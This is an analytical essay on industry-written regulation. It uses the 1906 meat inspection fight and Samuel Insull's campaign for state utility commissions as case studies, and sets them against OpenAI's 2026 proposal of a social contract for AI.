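# When industry leaders propose the social contract for a technology they build: business-authored reform from 1898 to the AI companies

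## How to tell public service from self-protection in industry-written reform

Business-authored reform is a law or public institution that the firms under it first proposed, drafted or decisively rewrote. The United States has a long record of it, and in 2026 the frontier AI companies (developers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) began adding to it by proposing the terms on which society should live with their product. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published on 6 April, places itself in a tradition of reform. It credits the Progressive Era and the New Deal with modernising the social contract for an age of electricity and mass production, and calls for something more ambitious now, in a passage reprinted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI's own summary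 of the paper, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, lists a public wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens or public services.

The Progressive Era ran from about 1900 to America's entry into the First World War in 1917, though some of its institutions are older. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads, in 1887, and the Federal Trade Commission in 1914. Both were independent commissions, a type that *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes as combining technical expertise with insulation from politics. The New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Great Depression from 1933 on, brought federal oversight of financial markets, legal protections for workers, and social insurance. Businesses influenced many of these reforms, and meat packers, electric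 utilities and securities dealers all helped shape rules for their own industries.

OpenAI anticipated the charge of self-protection. Its paper asks for AI regulation, but "not to entrench incumbents through regulatory capture". Incumbents are firms already established in a market, and entrenching them means protecting them from rivals, stronger rules or loss of control. Regulatory capture occurs when those who write or enforce regulation steer it towards the industry's interests and away from the public's. The disclaimer did not persuade everyone. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reported critics who called the ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Gardels, who edits the magazine *Noema*, advised readers to be wary of the company's self-interest but still thought the paper better than anything the politicians had produced. Both reactions depend largely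 on how far to trust the company. Historians and economists, who have argued for sixty years about what happens when an industry helps to write its own rules, have more evidence to draw on.

### Who wants regulation, and why

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, and the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. He and Claire Friedland had earlier looked for signs that regulating electric utilities lowered prices and found no evidence of it (ProMarket, 2022). That result led him to ask whether somebody wanted regulation for another reason. Only the state can lawfully compel people, he reasoned, and an industry can use that power to get money, keep out new rivals, handicap substitute products, and fix prices.

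Stigler's first example was oil import quotas, which then cost Americans $5 billion or more a year in higher prices. A cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have pleased the industry just as well, but existing refiners would have had to share it with every newcomer. From this he predicted that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. As evidence, he noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines, had not let in a single new major carrier since its creation in 1938. In interstate trucking, more than 5,000 applications for new certificates arrived each year while the number of licensed carriers kept falling. He acknowledged that politics prevents a perfect cartel. Small firms get more from regulation than their size would earn them in a market (the smallest refiners got import quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, the largest 3.8), and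 powerful outsiders also get a say.

Voters tolerate this because each loses only a little and has little reason to study the matter, while the firms stand to gain a lot and can help pay for campaigns. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI and expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules that legislators write to restrain them.

Stigler's evidence for his thesis was thin. His main test used state limits on truck weights in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railroads. The limits were tighter where the average rail haul was short, since trucks could compete for short hauls, and looser where farms owned many trucks. Stigler concluded that railroads and farmers were getting their way. But thinly populated states tend to have long rail hauls and also less to fear from a heavy truck on the road, so a legislature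 that cared only about safety might have produced the same pattern. Carrigan and Coglianese report this objection, which the political scientist Daniel Carpenter raised, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. They add a more basic one, that Stigler assumed without showing it that a rule which helps the industry must hurt the public. His theory also did not predict that Washington would remove much of the regulation of airlines, trucking and natural gas in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

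Historians on the left had reached a similar conclusion earlier through archival research. Gabriel Kolko, in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), argued that the Progressive Era was conservative because its laws preserved existing economic power. He thought big business had tried and failed to gain monopolies, contrary to the usual story that Washington stepped in to restrain them. Mergers had not stopped new competitors from appearing, so leading firms turned to the federal government for an order they could not impose themselves. He called the result political capitalism, the use of politics to give business stability, predictability and safety from political attack.

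Kolko saw mild federal regulation as a shield against states and towns, some of which were a good deal more radical than Congress in those years. His point bears on any industry that asks for a national law, and the shield is strongest when that law preempts, or overrides, state laws on the same subject. He thought the open questions were "what kind of regulation and by whom", not whether there would be regulation.

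James Weinstein took the argument further in *The Corporate Ideal in the Liberal State* (1968), a book about one organisation, the National Civic Federation. Ralph Easley organised it in 1900 to bring together executives, union leaders and public figures. By 1903 it had representatives from nearly a third of the 367 corporations with capital of $10 million or more, and Samuel Gompers of the American Federation of Labor was its first vice-president. According to *ジェームズ・ワインスタインの全国市民連盟観* (伊藤, 2022), a Japanese study of Weinstein's view of the Federation, he took it to embody what he called corporate liberalism, in which business leaders would grant moderate reforms and deal with conservative unions to preserve the corporate order. They had reason to hurry, since the Socialist Party had 118,000 members and about 1,200 people in public office by 1912. From 1908, under Seth Low as president, the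 Federation sponsored reforms to get ahead of more radical demands.

Both books are better on intentions than on effects. Kolko said he gave more weight to what businessmen had advocated before a law passed than to what the law did to them afterwards. In *Reconsidering Gabriel Kolko*, the free-market critics Bradley and Donway call his evidence surprisingly weak. MasterResource, a free-market energy blog, reports their charge that he trusted statements railroad men had made under threat of legislation. Bradley and Donway had to withdraw one accusation of a doctored quotation, though they stand by others, and Kolko covers the railroads mainly in a companion volume. But their point about threats is a good one, because we learn little about what someone wants when he praises a mild law to avoid a harsh one.

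Weinstein's account faces a different difficulty because business was not one party. The National Association of Manufacturers, which included many smaller firms, fought the Federation and rejected organised labour entirely. In a late book, *The Long Detour*, Weinstein also credited socialists with first proposing many of the programmes that later became American policy. If executives took over their enemies' ideas to disarm them, it is unclear in what sense the reforms were business-authored.

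Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) takes its title from Prohibition and from laws that banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported such laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited from them because legal sellers had to close. In the Independent Institute's retelling, the lesson is that public policies tend to have both moral and commercial supporters, and the moral ones supply the argument that a politician can repeat in public. Yandle, who had worked as a government economist, thought that industry and labour want protection "from competition, from technological change, and from losses" (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2025), and that a well-made rule can provide it while citizens believe the rule exists only for them.

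Sixteen years later, Yandle called the theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* points out that it leaves out voters. The bigger problem is that nearly every law has a moral backer and a commercial beneficiary, so finding both doesn't show that a law is bad. A drinking-water standard, for example, can enrich a filter manufacturer and also protect people's health.

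*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) addresses when an industry's influence amounts to capture and how anyone could prove it. Carpenter is the political scientist who criticized the truck regressions, and David Moss is a historian of economic policy. They complained that most people who allege capture make no serious attempt to establish cause. Under their definition, which Wallach quotes in a review of the book, capture occurs when regulation, in its text or its application, is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, by the intent and action of the industry itself. An accuser therefore has to say what the public interest required, show that the rule departed from it, and trace the departure to the industry, which takes more than evidence that a lobbyist was present.

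Moss and Carpenter also hold that capture is nearly always a matter of degree. Strong capture produces regulation that harms the public on balance, while weak capture produces regulation that does more good than harm but serves the public less well than it could. They think most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are weakly captured, and they suspect that strong capture is far less common. According to ProMarket, this means that capture alone seldom justifies dismantling a regulatory regime. ProMarket also concedes that capture is hard to measure, which is the approach's main weakness. Measuring it requires saying what the rule would have been without influence, and the parties usually disagree about that.

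### What a firm's support for a bill can prove

In an invented example, a company makes batteries for electric bicycles, and some of them catch fire. Legislators are considering two bills. The mild one would require a laboratory test, cost the company $10 million a year and prevent 40 fires. The harsh one would require a new design, cost the company $60 million a year and prevent 100 fires. The company would prefer that neither pass. If it backs the mild bill, that bill passes and the harsh one fails. If it fights both, either the harsh bill passes or neither does.

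| Chance that the harsh bill passes if the company fights both | Company's expected yearly cost if it fights | What the company does | Fires prevented, on average, if it fights | Fires prevented by the mild bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6 million | Fights both | 10 | 40 |
| 30% | $18 million | Backs the mild bill | 30 | 40 |
| 50% | $30 million | Backs the mild bill | 50 | 40 |

At 10 per cent the company does better to fight, since $6 million is less than $10 million. At 30 or 50 per cent it writes to the legislature to express its commitment to safety testing, though its attitude to regulation is the same in every row. This is strategic accommodation, in which a business supports a reform only because a worse one looks likely.

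A second, larger battery company expects that its small rivals cannot afford the laboratory test and that their customers will bring it an extra $15 million a year. The mild bill leaves it $5 million better off, so it would back the bill even if no harsh one were proposed. Its letter reads exactly like the other company's.

A company's letters supporting a reform don't show whether it wants to serve the public or protect itself, but other evidence sometimes does. If a harsher bill fails for an unrelated reason, a company that backed the milder reform to protect itself will lose interest, while one that wanted to serve the public will keep supporting it. Surviving private correspondence also helps, as does timing. A firm that asked for a test years before anyone proposed a redesign was probably not trying to avoid the redesign. Even with good archives, the motive can remain unclear, as it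 has for the employers who endorsed Social Security in the 1930s.

Even if we knew a company's motive, we would not know whether the law did any good. In the last two rows of the table, the first company has the same motive and makes the same choice, but its support leaves the public better off at 30 per cent (40 fires prevented against an expected 30) and worse off at 50 per cent (40 against 50). In the 50 per cent case the mild bill is still better than no law, so Moss and Carpenter would presumably call it weak capture at most, but it is worse than the bill it displaced. Many disputes about business-authored reform are really about which of these two comparisons to use.

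The second company is greedy, but it may still do the public a service. If no harsh bill was ever coming, its lobbying prevents 40 fires that would otherwise have happened, and buyers pay for this through higher prices once the small makers have gone. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much prices rise. In real politics, nobody knows the exact chance that a harsh bill was coming. The company guesses at it, and historians guess again later, knowing how things turned out.

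### Five questions for any such reform

Since statements of support are such poor evidence, it is better to ask about things that leave a record.

1. *Who wrote the reform, and what alternative was live?* The author may be a single firm or a trade association, a body through which firms in one industry set standards, share information and lobby. It may also be whoever rewrote someone else's bill in committee. The alternative matters as much as the author, because in the battery example it decides whether the mild bill was a gain. A rival bill with sponsors and a plausible majority is live. A pamphlet usually is not.

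2. *Who enforces it, and can it bind its author?* An agency with its own inspectors and a secure budget can act against the industry; one that relies on the industry for either may hesitate. Americans have also tried handing part of the job to business itself, which is a form of corporatism, an arrangement in which the state gives organised business, and sometimes labour, a formal share in making and enforcing rules. Under the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 an industry could write a code of fair competition, its own rules on prices, output, wages and trade practices, and the law gave them force. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private, industry-funded body that makes and enforces binding rules for its members under government supervision. What one wants to know in each case is whether enforcement ever cost the authors something they would rather have kept, such as a licence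 or a profitable practice.

3. *What did it do to entry and rivals?* This is Stigler's question, and a count of firms before and after is the place to start. Then look at how the costs fall. A fixed testing bill of $1 million a year is a nuisance to a company with sales of a billion and the end of one with sales of two million. Carrigan and Coglianese point to grandfather clauses, which exempt existing firms from a new requirement and so load its cost onto newcomers. A drop in the number of firms does not prove entrenchment, though. Some of those that left may have been the ones with the burning batteries.

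4. *Who paid and who received, in numbers?* Prices, wages, benefits, taxes, profits and injuries all count, in dollars or lives wherever anyone recorded them. The comparison should be with places that lacked the law, or with the trend before it, since prices that fall after a reform may have been falling already. A promise to share counts from the day the money moves.

5. *Could the public revise it later?* A legislature can amend an ordinary statute, and a new commissioner can set a new rate. Preemption makes revision harder, because it takes the states out of the matter and leaves Congress as the only place to go. So does a long franchise, or an agency that has come to depend on the industry for all its expertise. If Kolko was right that businesses sought safety from political attack, then a reform's resistance to change may have been a large part of its value to them. Durability can also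 serve the public, however. A pension that a later Congress finds hard to cut is worth more to the person drawing it.

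## Meat packers and federal inspection, 1906

Writers on regulatory capture probably cite meat inspection more often than any other case. In the familiar version, Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* disgusted the country in 1906, and Congress forced regulation on the big Chicago packers. Kolko argued the opposite, calling the packers "warm friends of regulation" and saying that they had been asking for federal inspection for twenty years. Neither version accounts well for June 1906, when the packers' allies in the House of Representatives rewrote, clause by clause, a bill that the Senate had already passed.

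### A stamp for the export trade

Packers such as Armour, Swift and Morris slaughtered cattle and hogs in Chicago and shipped the meat across the country in refrigerated railcars. Critics called them the Beef Trust. Newman (2024), in *Playing the Defense*, links the packers' interest in federal inspection to a collapse in exports. Between 1879 and 1883 Italy, France and Germany shut out American pork, citing hog cholera and trichinosis, a disease people catch from parasitic worms in undercooked pork. American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million a year later. In August 1890 Congress provided for inspection of export meat, but the bans stayed because nobody had to examine the animals at slaughter. The Meat Inspection Act of March 1891 required that examination. Germany, France, Italy and three other countries dropped their bans within two years, and by 1900 exports had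 recovered to $114 million.

The Treasury paid for inspection, and the inspectors went mostly to the larger plants. Newman reports that the government's stamp let the packers charge an extra eighth to a quarter of a cent. But a plant with an inspector lost the value of every animal he condemned, while a small rival without one could sell the same animal. By 1904 inspectors were examining 73 per cent of the big packers' kill, and the packers wanted their competitors under the same rules.

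Kolko gives the packers most of the credit for the 1891 law. Libecap (1992), in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection*, traces both that law and the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, in part, to the fears of local slaughterhouses that cheap refrigerated beef was displacing and of farmers who sold livestock to the packers. In a passage that the Mises Wiki's *Meat packing* quotes, he reports finding no evidence of a major health problem involving beef at the time.

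The two accounts are compatible. Newman describes butchers who spread stories of diseased Chicago meat and in 1889 lobbied twenty state legislatures to require live inspection of meat from other states, which would have shut out beef slaughtered in Chicago. A federal stamp was a response to both those stories and the European bans. The packers did want inspection in 1891, but partly because their rivals and foreign governments had made it hard to sell meat without it.

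### What the investigators found

Sinclair, a socialist, went to Chicago in 1904 to write about wage labour. Department of Agriculture investigators later accused him of deliberate misrepresentation, and Newman considers him unreliable at best. President Theodore Roosevelt, who thought the department too protective of its own inspectors, sent two outsiders: Charles Neill, the Commissioner of Labor, and James Bronson Reynolds, a lawyer who had worked in a New York settlement house. Neither knew the meat business. They spent two and a half weeks in Chicago, rejected most of the affidavits people offered them, and reported only what they had checked in person.

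Reynolds and Neill (1906), in *Conditions in Chicago Stock Yards*, thought the inspection of carcasses on the killing floor was careful and conscientious, but they objected that inspection stopped there. Beyond the cooling room, they saw workers shovel meat from dirty wooden floors and push it in rotten box carts. A freshly cleaned hog fell from its rail, slid part way into a men's privy, and went to the cooling room unwashed. Cans left the plants with a label stating that the contents had passed inspection under the Act of 1891, although no inspector had seen what went into them. In two plants, workers were washing the labels off old cans, heating the contents to freshen them, and preparing to ship them with new labels. One superintendent admitted that his stock was more than two years old.

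In a signed statement printed in The Houston Post (1906) on 5 June, the packers replied that every pound of meat in their plants came from animals the government had inspected and passed. That may well have been true, but it did not address the complaint.

### What changed in the House

Senator Albert Beveridge of Indiana had drafted a bill in May, exchanging drafts with the Secretary of Agriculture and consulting Reynolds. The bill would extend inspection to canned and processed meat and let the Secretary set sanitary rules for the plants. Beveridge attached it to the department's annual appropriation, and the Senate passed it on 25 May without opposition.

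In the House, Senator Beveridge's meat inspection amendment went to the Committee on Agriculture, chaired by James Wadsworth, a New York rancher. Its members included William Lorimer, a Chicago party boss who had vowed that the committee would never approve the amendment. Wadsworth had the lawyer of the National Live Stock Association prepare a version that the big packers could accept.

| | Beveridge amendment, May | House committee draft, mid-June | Act of 30 June |
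|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Packers, through fees | Treasury, $2 million | Treasury, $3 million a year |
| Date on canned meat | Yes | No | No |
| Appeals | Secretary of Agriculture has the last word | Federal circuit court can review any ruling | No clause on either point |

Roosevelt wanted a fee on each animal, which he said would never exceed 8 cents. He reasoned that if inspection depended on money from Congress, a later Congress could quietly end it by voting too little once the public had lost interest. Representative Crumpacker of Indiana, quoted in the newspaper article *Defends His Inspection Bill* (1906), objected that fees would ruin the small independent packers and leave the trade to the Trust. This is hard to believe, since 8 cents is a fifth of one per cent of the price of a $40 steer, the example a congressman used during the debate.

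A group of Democrats proposed an even lower fee of 5 cents for cattle and 3 cents for smaller animals, but the House never voted on it. Wadsworth brought up his bill on 19 June under a procedure that barred amendments and limited debate to twenty minutes a side (Congressional Record, 1906). John Sharp Williams of Mississippi, the Democratic leader, complained that the law would mainly benefit the packers, who had lost their markets through their own greed and ought to pay for it. He voted for it anyway. The final sum was nearly four times the old peak of $800,000, and Congress made it permanent, which partly addressed Roosevelt's worry. But it did not grow with the number of plants, as fees would have.

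The packers opposed putting dates on cans because they feared that shoppers would refuse old but edible ones. Given what Reynolds and Neill had seen, a date was the buyer's only easy protection against a two-year-old tin with a new label. The Act did help somewhat by requiring an inspector to supervise the sealing and labelling of each can and by making it a crime to tamper with a label.

The bitterest argument was over court review. Beveridge's text let a packer appeal from the inspector up to the Secretary, whose decision was final. According to Legal History Blog's *Newman on Progressive-Era Meat Inspection* (2018), the packers' lawyer complained that the government would be "deciding its own case all the way through", and the committee added a right of appeal to the federal courts at his request. Three Democrats on the committee called this right a sword over the inspectors' heads. In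 a letter to Wadsworth, reprinted in The Commoner's *Mr. Roosevelt and the Meat Inspection Bill* (1906), Roosevelt wrote that the bill's provisions could not have been worse if someone had designed them to prevent a remedy.

Wadsworth gave way, and his committee struck out both the right of appeal and the sentence that made the Secretary's decisions final. He told the House that the packers could still go to a federal judge. In practice, judges deferred to the department. In 1919, for example, the Supreme Court refused to overrule the Secretary's decision that a St. Louis firm could not sell a product high in cereal and water as sausage, because he had reached it fairly and on substantial evidence. The committee also dropped a one-year suspension of civil-service hiring rules, which would have let politicians choose the first inspectors.

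### Which plants the law covered

The Act applied to any plant that slaughtered cattle, sheep, swine or goats, or canned, salted, packed or rendered their meat, for sale in another state or abroad. From 1 October 1906 no railroad could carry such meat across a state line without the mark "Inspected and passed". Congress exempted farmers who slaughtered on their own farms and retail butchers supplying their customers, but they could still go to prison for knowingly shipping unfit meat to another state.

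The law did not cover poultry or any plant that sold only within its own state. Kolko notes that even in 1944 federal law covered only 68 per cent of the country's meat.

### Did the big packers want it?

Kolko's best evidence is the testimony of Thomas Wilson of Morris & Company, who spoke for the large packers at the House hearings in June. Wilson said they had always favoured extending inspection, and he wanted it extended to the small firms, which lost no meat to condemnations. In August the Secretary of Agriculture promised a meeting of packers the most severe inspection on earth, and they applauded. George Perkins wrote to the banker J. P. Morgan that the law would in effect give the packers a government certificate to use all over the world.

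Most of this evidence comes from the middle of a crisis or just after it. Wilson testified within days of the Reynolds and Neill report, when meat sales had already dropped. The packers' final concessions came late and under pressure. A cable of 18 June, printed in the Taranaki Daily News as *American Meat Scandals* (1906), attributed them largely to protests from British consumers. Kolko says the battle was only over cost and dates, but that leaves out the fight over the courts, in which the packers wanted a way to hold up the inspectors.

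Some of the evidence is more favorable to the packers. Philip Armour had invited a government scientist to inspect hogs at his plant in 1883, long before anyone proposed sanitary rules. For several years after 1906, Beveridge tried and failed to restore his lost clauses, and the packers fought the fee but kept defending inspection itself. Their support outlasted the threat, so it was not only strategic accommodation. They wanted an official stamp that the public paid for and that their small rivals also had to earn. They did not want the Senate's bill, and Newman, who is if anything more hostile to the law than Kolko, finds no point at which they lobbied for a government-enforced cartel.

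The 1891 and 1906 Acts were business-authored in different ways. The packers sought the 1891 Act, but in 1906 a novelist, two investigators, a senator and a president forced the subject on them, and the packers rewrote the resulting bill.

A reform that an industry rewrote is easier to judge because the original text survives. Moss and Carpenter's test for capture requires some idea of what the rule would have been without the industry's influence, and in this case the Senate had already passed that version. The packers' changes cost the public up to $3 million a year and removed the requirement to date cans. The final law was still much stronger than the 1891 law, so this was weak capture at most.

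The House might never have accepted Beveridge's text. Roosevelt evidently doubted that it would, since he admitted that he might sign even Wadsworth's earlier draft as a slight improvement.

### What inspection did, and to whom

The Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library's *Resource Packet* (2025) records that Reynolds returned about a year later and noted better sanitation, including drip pans under the trolleys that carried carcasses. By 1926 the service had inspectors at 913 plants in 259 cities and towns. That year they examined 68 million animals, condemning 282,000 outright and a million more in part. These figures measure the service's effort and not how much illness it prevented, but they show that it regularly destroyed property belonging to the industry it inspected.

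Federal inspection was open to corruption. Inspectors took home free cuts of meat, and once Congress made the packers pay for inspectors' overtime, a plant could reward a lenient inspector with extra hours. The workers Sinclair had written about gained little beyond cleaner uniforms.

Taxpayers bore the cost of inspection. At the Democrats' rates, packers would have paid between $2 million and $3.4 million for the animals of 1926. Newman thinks consumers paid far more, and repeats an industry estimate that the law added three to five cents a pound to meat, about a quarter of the price. I would not put much weight on that estimate, because packers had reason to blame the government for high prices. One of Newman's witnesses, a packer testifying in 1910, blamed high meat prices partly on the cost of sanitary plants. In 1926 inspectors condemned the entire carcass of fewer than one animal in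 200, so even if they were much harsher in the early years, the cost of rebuilding plants would have to explain nearly all of the increase.

The evidence on small packers is stronger, but the figures seem to conflict. Newman reports that the number of interstate packers fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910, while Kolko reports that the number of companies in the industry rose by 52 per cent between 1899 and 1909. Both can be right if small firms stopped shipping to other states but kept selling within their own, where federal inspection did not apply. In that case the national market would have lost competition, but fewer firms would have closed than Newman's figure suggests. The rules did burden small plants more. For instance, a packer needed separate facilities for pure and compound lard, and the big firms already had modern buildings.

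Public funding of inspection also created a barrier. The department had a limited budget, so it could decide that a plant was too small to justify an inspector, and a plant without one could not ship. Senator Millard Tydings of Maryland described new packers in his state who had brought their plants up to standard, then found that the service had no money to inspect them, while some 600 inspectors worked at the four biggest companies. Tydings told them to ship anyway. The government charged them, and it took him three months to get them an inspector. Under Roosevelt's fee, each new plant would have paid for its own inspection.

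### Why the packers were back in Washington by 1917

The inspection law did not cover prices, stockyard ownership, or agreements among packers. Armour, Swift and Morris had planned a giant merger in 1902. When Wall Street backed out, they cooperated through a joint firm, the National Packing Company, which they dissolved in 1912 under antitrust pressure. The First World War raised meat exports from $68 million in 1914 to $698 million in 1919. By 1919 the big packers had 69 per cent of federally inspected slaughter, up from 60 per cent in 1908. Inspection may have helped them increase their share, but war orders on that scale would have favoured the largest firms under any law.

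Consumers were furious about food prices, and cattle ranchers, who thought the packers were holding down livestock prices, had been lobbying for new antitrust cases. In 1917 President Woodrow Wilson directed the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. In 1920 his attorney general obtained a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, in which the packers agreed to sell their holdings in stockyards, cold storage, retail meat and other food businesses. Grocers, who feared competition from the packers, had also pressed for the decree. Farmers and small traders, the same kinds of people Libecap found behind the laws of 1890 and 1891, had won again, this time without the packers drafting the terms.

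Congress followed with the Packers and Stockyards Act of 1921, which put the packers' trading practices under the Secretary of Agriculture. The packers' court challenges delayed and weakened enforcement for more than a decade. The packers' share of inspected slaughter had fallen to 58 per cent by 1929, but Newman attributes that mostly to the slump of 1920–21, refrigerated trucks that let slaughterhouses move closer to the ranches, and grocery stores that bought directly from small packers.

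## Electric utilities and state regulation, 1898–1935

The meat packers wanted a government stamp but resisted most of what came with it. Samuel Insull, president of the Chicago Edison Company, went much further. On 7 June 1898 he told the National Electric Light Association, the industry's trade association, that public bodies should set its members' prices.

### What Insull asked for

Insull had come from England as a young man to be Thomas Edison's private secretary, and in 1898 he was also president of the association. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *1898's Historic Speech* reprints key passages of his address. "Acute competition necessarily frightens the investor", he said, so a company with rivals had to pay a high price for capital. He argued that a city would get the best service at the lowest price if one company served the whole territory, and that officials should protect the public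 by setting that company's charges at cost plus a reasonable profit. The more secure the company's territory, the lower its interest rate and the price of electricity would be. The magazine has also called this speech, which asked for regulation, *Our Industry's Declaration of Independence*.

The argument depends on how much capital the business needs. An electric company has to pay for generators and wires before it sells anything, so interest is a large part of its costs.

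Insull wanted to avoid both municipal socialism and acute competition, as he called them. Companies needed franchises, or permits, to run wires along public streets. Many cities granted overlapping franchises and let the companies compete. *The Origins of Political Electricity* (Bradley 1996) reports that some 45 firms had the legal right to sell electricity in Chicago in 1907. Not all of them intended to; promoters set up one dummy company purely to make Insull buy its franchise. But the rivalry benefited customers, or at least coincided with lower prices. Chicago Edison's price fell from 20 cents a kilowatt-hour in 1892 to 10 cents in 1897, while prices in general fell by about 7 per cent.

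The other threat to private utilities was city ownership. The country had a little over a hundred municipal electric plants in 1890, 728 in 1900 and 1,534 in 1910. Most were in small towns, but by the early 1900s New York, Chicago, Detroit and Cleveland were considering city ownership too. The economist Edward Bemis had collected the arguments for it in *Municipal Monopolies* (1899).

Scholars still dispute whether city plants were cheaper. The sociologists McGuire and Granovetter (1999), in *Using Public Policy-Making to Lock-In an Industry Structure*, hold that nearly all scholarly studies of the period found that city plants offered lower rates than private ones and service at least as good. Bradley, one of Kolko's free-market critics, answers that city plants paid almost no tax. He cites a 1932 comparison in which city plants, after adjusting for tax, charged substantially more than private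 plants of similar size. But a 1991 study by the economists William Hausman and John Neufeld found that municipal plants were the more efficient producers in this period.

Insull said that if public regulation failed, he would prefer city ownership to competing franchises. That preference is hard to reconcile with a simple fear of socialism, and it suggests that he most wanted the state to give him a territory closed to competitors.

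### How rate-of-return regulation works

The system that grew out of Insull's proposal is rate-of-return regulation. A commission works out what a company needs to earn and sets prices that should bring in that amount. Three months before his speech the Supreme Court had ruled, in a railroad case from Nebraska, that regulators must allow a fair return on the fair value of a company's property. For an invented electric company, the calculation goes like this:

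1. The commission adds up a year's running costs, such as coal, wages, repairs and taxes. They come to $900,000.
2. It adds depreciation, the year's share of the cost of plant that is wearing out, at $300,000.
3. It values the plant. The company spent $10 million on it, and past customers have already paid off $2 million through depreciation, so the rate base is $8 million.
4. It picks a fair rate of return. Half the money came from bondholders at 5 per cent and half from shareholders who expect 9, which averages 7 per cent. On $8 million that is $560,000.
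5. It adds the three sums to get the revenue the company needs, $1.76 million, and divides by expected sales of 40 million kilowatt-hours. The price is 4.4 cents.

The table repeats the calculation with one change at a time.

| | Base case | Investors accept 6% | Commission values the plant at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running costs and depreciation | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 |
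| Rate base | $8 million | $8 million | $10 million |
| Return | $560,000 | $480,000 | $700,000 |
| Revenue needed | $1,760,000 | $1,680,000 | $1,900,000 |
| Price per kilowatt-hour | 4.4 cents | 4.2 cents | 4.75 cents |

The middle column illustrates Insull's promise. If investors accept a return one point lower because the company's territory is protected, customers save 0.2 cents. The last column shows the danger that a generous valuation will cost customers more than the cheaper capital saves them. Companies had a strong reason to argue about step 3, because they earned a return on plant but not on coal or wages.

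The price stays fixed until the next rate case, so if a new turbine cuts the coal bill by $200,000 in the meantime, the company keeps the money and its return rises from 7 to 9.5 per cent. Geddes, in *A Historical Perspective on Electric Utility Regulation*, credits this lag with keeping both companies and customers happy from the 1920s to the 1960s. Costs kept falling, so companies earned more than their capital cost them while customers still saw prices drop. When fuel and interest costs jumped in the 1970s, prices lagged behind them and the companies suffered.

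### From one speech to thirty-three commissions

Most of Insull's colleagues did not want state regulation in 1898. They preferred to deal with city councils and saw state control of rates as a threat. The growth of municipal plants changed their minds. In 1907 a committee of the association, headed by Insull, warned that the public would demand city ownership if private companies did not replace competition with regulation. The full association adopted the report, accepting regulation as the lesser evil. For most of the industry this was a strategic accommodation, although Insull had wanted regulation for nine years.

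In the same year the National Civic Federation, the alliance of executives and conservative union leaders that Weinstein wrote about, published a three-volume study of public and private utilities in America and Britain. The Federation advertised the study as impartial, but McGuire and Granovetter found in its private letters that electric companies, their executives and their suppliers paid almost all of the $150,000 cost. Ralph Easley, who organised the study, had the fund-raiser tell donors that they were supplying material to fight municipal ownership. Insull suggested which electric executives should sit on the committees. City plants opened their books to the investigators but the private companies refused, so the study could hardly make its central comparison between public and private utilities.

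Even so, the committee did not simply write down what its donors wanted. It agreed unanimously that free competition had failed. Nineteen of its 21 members backed regulated monopoly, under public or private ownership, and twenty thought cities should be able to borrow enough to take over a company. Its members included Bemis and Frank Parsons, a well-known advocate of public ownership, who used his part of the conclusions to argue that city plants in both countries were efficient and largely free of corruption. McGuire and Granovetter also found little evidence for some historians' belief that utility executives started the study. The companies' influence was probably greatest after publication. Early reviewers called the report inconclusive, but the Federation presented it as a clear recommendation for regulation and held dinners in several cities to explain it. The utilities paid to send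 advance copies to newspapers and officials.

State laws followed within months. In 1907 New York turned its two-year-old gas and electricity commission into a full public service commission, and Wisconsin created one with control over entry, rates and service. John Commons, the University of Wisconsin economist who drafted the Wisconsin law, had written the chapter on city lighting in Bemis's book and then worked on the Federation's study alongside Insull. His law became the model for other states. It required new companies to obtain a certificate of public convenience and necessity, in effect the commission's permission to compete. Existing franchises became indeterminate, meaning they no longer expired, and a city could end one only by buying the company's assets. Companies also needed the commission's approval to add capacity or issue shares and bonds.

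Massachusetts had regulated electricity since 1887. Bradley counts 33 commissions by 1915, including nine that states created in 1913 and one created by the District of Columbia. Illinois, Insull's state, got its commission in 1914. AT&T, the telephone monopoly, was making a similar bargain with the states in these years.

Bradley mentions that the municipal bond market collapsed soon after the 1907 reports, which made it harder for cities to build plants. The industry remained enthusiastic about regulation, which suggests that it wanted more than protection from city ownership. But the evidence is not clear-cut, because the number of municipal plants kept rising until 1923, when it reached 3,083. The plants were small, and in 1922 city systems served only 13 per cent of the population.

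The commissions were friendly at first. In 1917 they approved about 90 per cent of applications for higher rates, though many were surely justified because wartime inflation had pushed up the price of coal. Two years later Insull complained that regulation in Illinois had reached a crisis. He feared that the commission would cut rates for the sake of cutting them, which suggests that the regulation he had sponsored could at least cost him money.

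### Did Insull's promise come true?

Insull had promised cheaper capital and, through it, cheaper electricity. Economists have tested both.

*The Market for Capital and the Origins of State Regulation* (Hausman and Neufeld, 2002) uses data on individual companies' bonds from 1910 to 1919 to compare borrowing costs with and without state regulation. Regulation lowered them, as the executives had expected, but only by a small amount. In the example above, cutting borrowing costs by a full percentage point lowers the price by just 0.2 cents, so a small reduction could not have done much for customers. *Effects of Regulation on Utility Financing* (Taggart) finds that the early commissions also affected how companies raised money, and may have pushed them towards debt and preferred shares.

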